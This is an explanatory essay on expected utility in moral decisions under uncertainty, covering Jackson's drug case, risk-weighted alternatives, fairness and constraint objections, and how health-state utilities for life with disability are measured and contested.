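# Expected utility in moral decisions under uncertainty, and the problem of assigning utilities to lives with disability

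## What a moral calculation under uncertainty consists of

Expected utility is a way of ranking options whose outcomes are uncertain. Economists and decision theorists developed it as an account of rational choice, and moral philosophers use the same calculation to ask what a person ought to do. In medicine, and in decisions about having children, one possible outcome is often a life with a disability. The calculation then requires a number for that life, to compare with the number for a life without the disability. People disagree about how to find such a number and whether one exists.

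### The parts of the calculation

The calculation starts with the options, the acts open to the person choosing. Each option can lead to one or more outcomes, depending on the state of the world, meaning the part of the situation that the chooser does not control. For example, "prescribe penicillin" is an option, "the patient is allergic to penicillin" is a state, and together they determine the outcome.

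A moral calculation under uncertainty assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, treats a probability as a degree of belief and describes a way to measure it. Someone is offered a choice between a bet that a certain party will win the next election and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red. If she does not mind which bet she gets, her probability that the party will win is 0.7. The method works for events that happen only once, such as a particular pregnancy or operation. Degrees of belief must still be consistent with each other. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4 has made a mistake, because the two must add up to 1.

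The remaining part is utility, a number for how strong the reason is to bring an outcome about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* puts the parts together in a formula that one can write as follows:

EU(A) = Σ P(O given A) × U(O)

The expected utility of an option A is the sum, over each possible outcome O, of the utility of O multiplied by its probability given A. The theory recommends an option with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "given A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, P(A and O) divided by P(A), while causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The two readings differ when choosing an act is evidence about the state of the world, which it is not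 in the example below.

### Jackson's drug case

The standard illustration comes from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

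The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 90 to a partial cure, 100 to a full cure and −100 to death, and simplifies the case by assuming the partial cure is certain.

| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1 × 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) | 0 |
| Drug C | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) | 0 |

Jill ought to prescribe drug A, even though it is the one drug she knows is not the best for John. One of B and C would cure him completely, and each has a 50% chance of being the best drug. The case therefore refutes the rule that under uncertainty one should do whatever is most likely to turn out best.

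The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, reached the same result using the example of a flooding mine. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and there is time to close only one of three floodgates. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers of lives saved are 5, 5 and 9, so one ought to close the third gate, even though one of the other two would certainly have saved all ten.

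With even odds, the exact utilities hardly matter in Jill's case, because drug A has the highest expected utility as long as a partial cure has a utility above 0. They matter more once she has some evidence in favour of B. If p is the probability that B is the cure, B's expected utility is 100p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds 90 only when p is above 0.95. If death counts as −10,000 instead of −100, the threshold rises to about 0.999. So if Jill is 97% sure that B is the cure, she should prescribe it under the first set of utilities but not the second, even though her evidence is the same.

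The choice of zero and unit, on the other hand, does not affect the ranking of the options. If we add 100 to every utility in the original table and divide by 200, death becomes 0, a full cure 1 and a partial cure 0.95. Drug A still comes first, with an expected utility of 0.95 against 0.5 for each of the other two options. Health economists use a scale of this kind for health-state utilities, with being dead at 0 and full health at 1. A utility of 0.95 means that the partial cure is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.95 chance of a full cure and a 0.05 chance of death.

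### Facts, evidence and beliefs

"What ought Jill to do?" has more than one answer, because "ought" can be relative to different things. Suppose that B is in fact the fatal drug, that the medical literature leaves the matter open, and that Jill has misread a table and feels sure that B is the cure. Given the facts, she ought to prescribe C. Given the evidence, she ought to prescribe A. Given her beliefs, she ought to prescribe B. Parfit's later definitions of "wrong", which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* quotes, separate the same three senses: an act can be wrong in the fact-relative, the evidence-relative or the belief-relative sense. (In the 1988 draft Parfit used "subjectively right" for what an agent ought to do given what she has reason to believe, which is the evidence-relative sense. Other writers keep "subjective" for the belief-relative one.)

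Some philosophers hold that only one of these is the real "ought", and others accept several. The fact-relative sense is of little use to the person deciding, because she cannot act on facts she does not have. It is also a poor guide to blame. Parfit notes that utilitarians have said that Hitler's parents acted wrongly, objectively speaking, in having a child. This sounds absurd only if it is taken as blaming them. Similarly, a prenatal test or a prognosis gives evidence about how a life will go, and later events can show that a choice turned out badly without showing that it was the wrong one to make.

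The formula can be used as a standard of rightness, which settles which act is right, or as a decision procedure, which a person works through before acting. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who dwell on the practical difficulty of applying utilitarianism confuse the two. According to *Actual Utility, The Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), some utilitarians instead answered the same complaint by replacing actual utility with expected utility, since nobody can tell which act will have the best results. That change helps Jill, but not a person who lacks the time and information to work out an expected utility.

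Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, collected cases in which calculating defeats its own purpose. In some emergencies, the best result requires acting before there is time to deliberate. A timid employee who weighs up whether to ask for a raise will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker must not reflect on the value of concentrating. Calculation also leads to a regress, because someone who must calculate how long to deliberate must first calculate how long to spend on that calculation. Railton concludes that a person committed to bringing about the best outcomes can, for that reason, refuse to calculate in much of life. He judges acts by their actual outcomes, but remarks that expected value would serve the argument as well.

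The distinction matters for objections to putting numbers on disabled lives. If parents who multiplied probabilities by utilities came to love their child less, that would be a reason not to do the calculation, but the option with the highest expected utility might still be the right one. But a health service that routinely applies the formula has adopted it as a procedure and is responsible for the effects of using it.

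### Four things called utility

The philosopher John Broome observed in *Utility* (1991) that "utility" means usefulness in plain English. Jeremy Bentham narrowed the word to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Writers on ethics and medicine now use it for four different quantities.

In much of economic theory, "utility" stands for preference, so one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Elsewhere in economics, and in much of philosophy, it stands for well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A health-state utility is a number assigned to a state of health, regardless of what else the life contains. Utility can also stand for moral value in a broad sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing an outcome. Those reasons may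 include things other than anyone's good, such as who performs the act.

A calculation of what someone ought to do must use the fourth kind of utility, but researchers can collect only preferences, reports about health and reports of how people's lives are going. Moving from one kind of number to another requires an argument, which is easy to overlook because they are all called "utility".

The best-studied mistake is to treat preferences as a measure of well-being. It is easiest to see by starting with money, as in Baron's example of a choice between $9.50 for certain and an even chance of $16 or $4. If the utility of money is the square root of the amount, the gamble has an expected utility of 3, the average of 4 and 2. The certain sum has a utility of slightly more than 3, so it is better even though the gamble pays $10 on average. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, points out that a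 person may be just as cautious about well-being as about money. Suppose three possible lives would contain 0, 4 and 16 units of well-being, and a person's choices under risk give them utilities of 0, 2 and 4. Treating those utilities as amounts of well-being would put the second life halfway between the other two, when it is only a quarter of the way up.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, one can construct a utility function whose expected value those preferences maximize. Broome argues that the proof does not make this function a measure of how well her life goes, and that economists who assumed it did were probably misled by their own vocabulary. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends the economist John Harsanyi, who used these utilities to measure well-being.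 She denies that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that the utilities could fail to match. If she is right, how large one difference in well-being is compared with another is partly a matter of definition. Even then, people might not prefer what is good for them, which is a pressing concern when they state preferences about a disability they have never had.

Health and well-being also differ. Medicine often counts benefit as longer life or as the treatment and prevention of disease, whereas a utilitarian counts well-being in a broader sense, as the philosophers Savulescu and Birks explain in *Bioethics*. A health-state utility of 0.8 represents a loss of health. Concluding that people in that state live a fifth less well would require evidence about their lives, and concluding that saving one of them matters a fifth less would require a moral argument.

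### What "disability" means

The utility assigned to a life with disability also depends on what one takes a disability to be. On the medical model, the disadvantages that disabled people face come from the condition of their bodies and minds, while on the social model they come from the way society treats people with impairments. Impairments are the bodily or mental characteristics themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* notes that writers rarely defend the medical model openly, although doctors and philosophers often take parts of it for granted.

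An influential early statement of the social model comes from a November 1975 meeting between two British organisations, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) and the Disability Alliance, a federation that campaigned on disabled people's incomes. Their *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) records the Union's view that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The Union held that society imposed disability on top of impairment by shutting people out of work, education, housing and the rest of ordinary life. It regarded poverty as one symptom of that exclusion and criticised the Alliance for treating poverty in isolation.

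The Union spoke only of physical impairment, and later writers extended the social model to intellectual and psychiatric conditions. Critics object that strong versions of the model leave out the effects of impairment itself, such as pain or fatigue that better access would not relieve. Defenders reply that the model only reserves the word "disability" for the social part. Livesley (2025), in *Disability as Subordination*, likewise finds that the model commits its adherents to less than many people think. The World Health Organization's 2001 classification takes a middle position, describing disability as an interaction between health conditions and a person's surroundings.

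The two models differ on what can change the utility assigned to a life with disability. If a disadvantage comes from the body, it will follow the person from one society to another unless medicine removes it. If it comes from stairs, employers and schools, a utility measured in one town partly reflects conditions in that town. Neither model settles what to do about the disadvantage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, treatment may sometimes be the quickest way to escape discrimination, and whether anyone should have to be treated for that reason is a moral question.

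### Three kinds of choice

Three kinds of decision involve assigning a utility to a life with disability. One is how to treat a person who is already alive. Jill's choice is of this kind, as is the choice whether to perform an operation that may restore a patient's hearing but may damage her balance. The calculation compares possible futures of a single person, who can often say what she thinks of them.

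The calculation also applies to dividing care between people. Baron shows that this can closely resemble a decision about one patient. If a treatment carries a 5% risk of death, a patient weighs a probability of 0.05, while an official who recommends it to 1,000 such patients should expect 50 deaths. The two calculations agree because Baron assumes that every patient has the same prospects and the same utilities. That assumption fails when a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients, one of them disabled. Giving the bed to one patient now denies it to the other, and assigning a lower utility to life with the disability can determine who gets it.

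The remaining kind of decision is about which person will exist. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Parfit, Betty can conceive now and have a child whose life will be hard but worth living, or wait and have a different child whose life will be better. Savulescu and Birks describe a couple with two embryos, one of which has a predisposition to eczema. They recommend implanting the other because they think eczema lowers well-being. They also accept that a utilitarian would have no objection to selecting for a disability if it did not reduce the chance of a very good life. In these decisions, the two numbers being compared belong to different possible people, neither of whom exists yet to be better or worse off.

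The uncertainty discussed so far is about facts. Jill does not know which drug is fatal, and a laboratory test would end her doubt. Moral uncertainty is doubt about the values themselves. A couple might know exactly which condition their child would have, how it would develop and what support they could count on, and still be unsure whether it is wrong to choose against such a child. Some philosophers think the couple should assign a credence, or degree of belief, to each moral view and then average over the views, much as Jill averages over outcomes. Others deny that a person's uncertainty about morality changes what she ought to do.

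## Whether to weigh outcomes by their probability

Weighing outcomes by their probability gives the right answer in Jackson's drug case, but so do other rules. A doctor who compared only the drugs' worst outcomes would also prescribe drug A, without needing to know how likely the others were to kill. The argument for weighing outcomes by probability therefore has to rest on something other than this case.

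### From axioms to a formula

One traditional argument for weighing outcomes by their probability appeals to the long run. If someone takes the same gamble many times, her average gain is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the gamble's expected utility. A hospital that performs an operation thousands of times has more reason to care about that average than a patient who undergoes it once. The argument also assumes that the trials are independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example in which they are not. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread.

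A second argument starts from axioms, or rules that a person's preferences should satisfy, and it applies to single choices. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version the preferences are between lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. There are four main axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
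- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: her preference between A and B stays the same when each becomes one prize in a larger lottery whose other prizes are identical.

The continuity axiom rules out infinite values. If death were infinitely bad, no benefit short of survival would justify any added risk of it, yet people accept a small risk of death when they cycle to the shops to save half an hour. The completeness axiom is doubtful when the outcomes are whole lives, since it may be impossible to rank some pairs of lives.

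Leonard Savage's version of the theory (1954) does not take probabilities as given, and it replaces independence with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options lead to the same result in some state of the world, that result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose two treatment plans would have identical effects if a tumour is benign. The choice between them should then depend only on what each would do if the tumour is malignant.

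Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves that anyone who satisfies the four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. The idea behind the proof is short. Take a patient for whom a cure is the best outcome and death the worst, and set their utilities at 1 and 0. By continuity, any outcome in between is exactly as good as a gamble with some probability u of a cure and 1 − u of death. Let u be that outcome's utility. Now suppose a treatment will leave her with one of two impairments, with equal probability, and that their utilities are 0.85 and 0.95. Independence lets us replace each impairment with the gamble that is exactly as good. The treatment is then as good as a single gamble with this chance of a cure:

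0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.9

That is also the treatment's expected utility. Since she prefers a greater chance of a cure to a smaller one, she must rank every treatment by its expected utility.

The theorem does not show that the axioms are correct or that the patient has these probabilities and utilities in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is equally accurate to describe someone with these preferences as having incoherent beliefs and following a different rule.

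The proof also explains why rescaling the utilities in Jill's table changed nothing. Death was set at 0 and a cure at 1, but any two numbers in the same order would have worked, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both work for temperature. So a life with a utility of 0.8 is not necessarily twice as good as one with a utility of 0.4. On a scale where death is 0.5 and a cure is 1, the same two lives have utilities of 0.9 and 0.7.

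The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Counting death as −10,000 instead of −100 left Jill's outcomes in the same order but could change which drug she should prescribe. A calculation about disability therefore needs more than a ranking of lives from best to worst.

### What Harsanyi added about other people

The axioms so far concern one person's preferences. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that extends the argument to the good of several people. He assumed that expected utility theory applies to both what is good for each person and what is best overall, and that the overall ranking is impartial. He also assumed the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that if one option is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account, it is better overall, and that if two options are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. It follows that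 the best option is the one with the greatest expected total of people's utilities.

Suppose one policy gives each of two patients a utility of 0.5 for certain, while under another a coin toss decides which patient gets 1 and which gets 0. Each patient's expected utility is 0.5 under either policy, so by the Pareto principle the policies are equally good. The two results of the coin toss are also equally good, because impartiality makes it irrelevant which patient gets the 1. By the expected utility formula, each result must then be as good as giving both patients 0.5. Only the total utility counts, so an unequal result is no worse than an equal one with the same total.

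If someone accepts the expected utility formula for her own choices, Harsanyi's theorem removes much of her freedom to decide how to weigh one person's good against another's. But the theorem assumes that different people's utilities are on a common scale, which their separate preferences do not supply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it also applies only to a fixed population, so it cannot rank the options of parents choosing which child to have.

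### An operation with a one in ten risk of death

Suppose an operation cures an impairment with probability 0.9 and kills the patient with probability 0.1. Without it, she will live with the impairment for certain. If death has a utility of 0 and a cure has a utility of 1, the operation's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Maximising expected utility therefore means choosing the operation only if life with the impairment has a utility below 0.9, such as 0.85.

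Many people would hesitate, which fits a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No set of utilities fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.1 × U($5m) + 0.01 × U($0) to be greater than 0.11 × U($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller.

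Some philosophers regard such preferences as mistakes. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats them as rational and uses a rule that allows for them, risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each further gain, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r represents her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², gains that come only in the better cases count for less than they do in expected utility.

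Buchak's own example is a choice between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up that may turn out at 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the job. With r(p) = p², its value is much lower:

1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) = 3.1001

The operation's worst outcome is death, with a utility of 0, and its only gain is the cure, so its value is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. This is less than 0.85, so the patient should refuse.

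Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities do not settle how much a person should care about the worse possibilities compared with the better ones. Averaging the utilities, weighted by probability, is one answer, but she sees no special reason to require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to represent both as valuing the second cup less than the first. Buchak does not defend every degree of caution. In her view, someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent but is unreasonable.

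The best-known objection is that people who violate independence will fail to follow their own plans. Suppose a person with Allais's preferences will draw one of 100 tickets. Of these, 89 carry a fixed prize. If she draws one of the other 11, she must choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she wants to gamble if the fixed prize is nothing and to take the certain million if the fixed prize is $1 million. Once she has drawn one of the 11 tickets, the fixed prize no longer affects what she can get. If she then considers only what she can still win, she will make the same choice in both situations and abandon her plan in one of them. Defenders of risk-weighting reply that she can stick to her plans, or that abandoning one is acceptable.

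How much the two rules differ on the operation depends on how the 0.85 was obtained. In the proof above, a utility of 0.85 means that the patient would accept a 15% risk of death to escape the impairment. If the number means that here, she contradicts herself by refusing a 10% risk. Buchak's rule is useful when the number is a judgement of how good the life is, made without reference to gambles. A patient who judges it at 0.85 and weights a probability p as p² would accept only about an 8% risk of death, since 0.92² is roughly 0.85. A standard gamble would put her utility at 0.92, which is why *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) notes that the method depends on risk neutrality. An expected-utility theorist can also allow her to refuse the operation, by treating utility as a measure of her preferences and setting it at 0.9 or above.

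### Whose attitude to risk should count

If the patient is unconscious or a baby, someone else must decide whether to operate. Settling on 0.85 is then not enough, because the decision also depends on how much caution to apply. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three positions: the decision-maker may use any rational attitude to risk, including her own; she must use one particular attitude for everyone; or she must use the patient's own attitude where she can find it out.

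Buchak combines the last two. She imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly eases a pulled muscle. A person could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks one should choose ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk is unknown. Her principle is to follow a person's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She argues that if heat left the acquaintance in intense pain, "it might have been a spasm, and then heat would have helped" would be a poor answer to give him afterwards. On this principle, if weighing by p² is reasonable, a surgeon who knows nothing of the patient's attitude should not operate when the impairment has a utility of 0.85.

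The philosopher Luc Bovens disagrees about patients whose attitude to risk is known. He thinks a decision-maker can reasonably be more cautious for them than they would be for themselves, because she may be unwilling to let a disaster happen while she is responsible. Others have argued for less caution in some cases where the patient's attitude is unknown, for instance when a gamble gives a badly off person her only chance of a minimally decent life. In practice, people follow none of these principles closely. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis that found little relation between what people choose for others and what they predict those others would choose.

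Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. Doctors already defer to patients' views of how good or bad each outcome would be, out of respect for autonomy and because a patient's preferences are good evidence of what benefits her. Makins argues that both reasons also apply to attitudes to risk. If a patient regrets her own attitude, for example because she always plays safe and wishes she did not, he thinks the doctor should use the attitude she endorses on reflection. Makins also cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their clinical decisions.

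Much of this dispute depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a surgeon knowingly takes a greater risk than a cautious patient would accept, and the operation succeeds. If she values safety for its own sake, the surgeon has deprived her of something despite the cure. If caution is only her way of pursuing other goals, as Buchak believes, she has everything she wanted, and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* concludes that the case for deferring to her attitude is then much less clear. A newborn has no attitude to defer to, so parents and doctors need some version of Buchak's default or an argument for a different one.

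Deference also becomes harder when one policy covers many patients. Suppose 1,000 people each judge life with the impairment at 0.85 and weight a probability p as p², so that all of them would refuse the operation. If their risks are independent, however, operating on everyone would almost certainly cure about 900 and kill about 100, for an average utility of 0.9 instead of 0.85. A health service that considered only total utility would operate on them all, against their wishes. Baron argues that departing from the utilitarian rule in such a case could leave every member of the group worse off, but he assumes that expected utility measures each person's good, which these patients do not accept.

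Buchak extends her rule to the distribution of benefits among people. She asks what policy someone would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which member of society she would be. A cautious chooser would give extra weight to the worst positions, so Buchak concludes that policy should do the same for people who are worse off. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that, when the policies themselves are risky, her approach can override preferences that everyone rationally shares and can guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that the chooser should reason as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak (2026) still defends a close connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits among many.

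### A fair chance for each patient

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument in 1967. Suppose that Ann and Bob both need the last bed in intensive care and would benefit equally from it. If giving the bed to Ann has value v, then under impartiality giving it to Bob also has value v. The expected value of tossing a coin is 0.5v + 0.5v, which is also v. On Harsanyi's premises, tossing a coin is therefore exactly as good as simply picking Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. His preference violates the sure-thing principle, because the result is no better than one the doctor could have chosen directly, however the coin lands.

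Defenders of the formula usually reply that the outcomes are incompletely described. "Ann gets the bed after a fair toss" differs from "Ann gets the bed because the doctor picked her", and one can give the first a higher utility. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have worked out a version in which the value of an outcome can depend on what might have happened instead. The main worry about such replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if any difference can count as part of the outcome, the axioms no longer exclude anything. In Diamond's case the redescription seems justified, because a patient who never had a chance of the bed has a recognisable complaint, whatever theory of decision he holds.

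The reply means that someone must decide how much a fair chance is worth before calculating expected utility. That decision matters more when the patients differ. If Bob has a disability and the calculation uses a utility of 0.95 for his survival and 1 for Ann's, Ann gets the bed every time if the formula has no value for fairness.

### Constraints against harming

Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and some philosophers hold that no benefit can justify killing an innocent person. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how such an absolute prohibition could apply to an act that only might be of the forbidden kind. If it forbids every act with a probability above zero of being a wrongful killing, it forbids almost everything, including driving a friend to the airport. A prohibition that applies only when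 the probability is exactly 1 would almost never apply. The remaining option is to set a threshold between these extremes, such as 10%, and forbid acts whose probability of being a wrongful killing is above it.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith presented a case against thresholds in 2006. Two skiers are coming down different slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. It is permissible to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people but not one who is unaware of the danger, and you cannot tell which kind either skier is. Suppose that each has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, and that you may act only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%. You may then shoot either skier. But the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both. If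 the two shots count as separate acts, you may fire both, but you still may not kill both skiers with a single bullet, even though the number of bullets can hardly matter.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. On their view, both shots are permissible because neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of wrongful killing. Huemer observes that this would let someone expose a great many people to risks just below the threshold, making serious harm to some of them practically certain, while forbidding a risk to one person just above it. Criminal courts pose the same difficulty, because any system that convicts people on less than complete certainty will eventually punish someone innocent, and a complete ban on doing so knowingly seems to rule out having courts.

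A surgeon might answer that prohibitions of this kind apply only to intended harm, and that she does not intend her patient's death. On this reading the prohibitions allow ordinary surgery, but the skier case remains unresolved because the shooter intends to harm the skiers and is unsure only whether they are innocent.

Expected utility theory can represent a strict constraint without a threshold. Suppose the total value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. Then no number of lives could justify killing someone known to be innocent, but saving enough of them could justify a risk of up to 10% of killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the drawback of extreme caution when the total is already close to the limit. With a limit of 100, saving the millionth life must also count for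 far less than saving the first. Someone who finds that unacceptable can apply the constraint first and use expected utility only to compare the options the constraint permits.

### Imposing risks on other people

The patient who has the operation both risks death and gets the benefit of a cure. In other cases one person benefits and another bears the risk, as when a factory pollutes the air of a nearby town. The formula adds the benefit and the risk together regardless of who gets each. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects this. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

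Hansson's condition permits many risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from cars, ambulances and deliveries. Where everyone faces similar risks for similar benefits, Hansson's principle and the formula will often lead to the same conclusion. They differ when a policy has a high expected total because a few people bear risks for the benefit of many others.

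Another difficulty is that a rule can be a good bet for everyone and still turn out badly for some people. Contractualists, who think that moral rules must be justifiable to each person, disagree about whether a rule must be acceptable to each person in advance or after the event, once it has harmed some of them. Judging in advance permits ordinary driving, but judging afterwards may not, since it is hard to justify a pedestrian's death to her by pointing to the minutes that other people saved.

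The formula also treats a reckless act that happens to hurt nobody as equal to a safe act with the same result, though someone whom a driver narrowly missed may feel wronged. One can again include the danger in the description of the outcome. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the wrong may lie in what the driver had reason to believe, not only in the objective chance of an accident, so the description would also have to include the driver's evidence. The calculation then depends on prior judgements about who may endanger whom, so it cannot replace them.

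### Effects that nobody can foresee

An operation has consequences long after the patient leaves hospital. Whether she lives, and whom she meets, affects who is later born, and those people will affect others in turn. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such effects do not simply fade away like ripples in a pond, and that a theory which counts them leaves us clueless about what to do. If one possible distant effect is a million times as important as the patient's life, a difference of one in a million in its probability matters as much as her survival. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. (A separate difficulty, in which tiny probabilities of extreme stakes dominate the calculation, is also important for moral uncertainty.)

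Greaves answers part of the objection. Picking up a pen with the left hand rather than the right may eventually cause more typhoons or fewer, but the evidence is perfectly balanced, so the two possibilities cancel out and one can ignore them. She accepts that other cases are harder. A government deciding whether to fund a life-saving treatment may have some evidence that a larger population will help later generations and some that it will harm them, with no clear way to weigh the two. A range of probabilities may describe its uncertainty more accurately than a single one, and each option would then have a range of expected utilities.

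Philosophers disagree about how to choose when there is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Greaves tentatively holds that there may be no determinate answer about which option one ought to choose. On a more permissive view, one may choose any option that is best on some probability within the range, but Andreas Mogensen objects that this would in practice permit almost anything. Other rules give definite answers by requiring caution about unknown probabilities themselves. Simple rules of thumb do not entirely avoid the problem, since we have little feedback about which ones work well over centuries.

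Cluelessness is most serious for theories that count all consequences equally, including distant ones. A surgeon whose duty is to her patient can reasonably leave unknown future generations out of her decision. That limit comes from a view about her role, so a strict utilitarian would need a different justification for it.

### When the formula settles a choice

For the operation, the attitude to risk affects the decision only if life with the impairment has a utility between 0.81 and 0.9. Below that range both rules favour operating, and above it both favour refusing. The range narrows as the risk of death falls. With a 50% risk it runs from 0.25 to 0.5, and with a 1% risk from about 0.98 to 0.99.

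A patient and her doctor can calculate expected utility using several plausible utilities and more than one attitude to risk. If the same option comes out best each time, they have a good reason to choose it without first deciding which theory is correct. If the answer changes, they know which assumption to discuss. This method works best when one person receives both the benefit and the risk, and when the probabilities come from a reasonable number of similar cases. When the benefit and the risk fall on different people, somebody has to decide what fairness and rights require before using the totals to choose.

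Both rules require a fairly reliable utility for life with the impairment. If one way of asking about the impairment gives 0.7 and another gives 0.95, both rules favour operating at 0.7 and refusing the operation at 0.95, so the decision depends on which question was asked.

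## How the utility of living with a disability is measured

Researchers assign a utility to life with a disability by asking people to make choices or judgements about it. Some ask what risk of death a person would accept for a cure, some ask how many years of life she would give up for one, and others ask which of two people is healthier. Even when one person answers all of these questions carefully, her answers can give different utilities.

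### Risks of death and years of life

The standard gamble offers a choice between living in some state of health for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills at once. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. That probability is the state's utility:

u = p

The standard gamble is an interview question based on the gamble in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. If a woman with paralysed legs would accept at most a 15% risk of death to recover the use of them, life with paralysed legs has a utility of 0.85 for her, where death is 0 and full health is 1.

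The time trade-off uses time instead of risk. The person compares t years in the state with a shorter period of x years in full health, each followed by death. When she finds them equally good,

u = x ÷ t

If a respondent considers 8 healthy years as good as 10 years with paralysed legs, the utility of living with paralysed legs is 0.8. If she refuses to give up any time, the utility is 1, whether she refuses because she thinks the paralysis would not trouble her or because she thinks it is wrong to bargain with years of life.

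In a simpler method, the visual analogue scale, people mark a health state on a line between the worst and best health they can imagine, without having to say what they would sacrifice for better health. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, report that some economists consider its scores biased and less consistent than those from other methods.

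### States rated worse than dead

Some people would rather die at once than live in a particular state. They would accept any risk of death to escape it, so the interviewer has to change the question. In the standard gamble, the choice becomes one between immediate death and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise leaves the person in the state. At indifference, p × 1 + (1 − p) × u = 0, and so

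u = −p ÷ (1 − p)

Someone who would need at least a 20% chance of full health gives the state a utility of −0.25, while someone who would need at least a 90% chance gives it a utility of −9. Utilities under this formula cannot rise above 1 but can fall without limit, so a few extreme answers can dominate an average.

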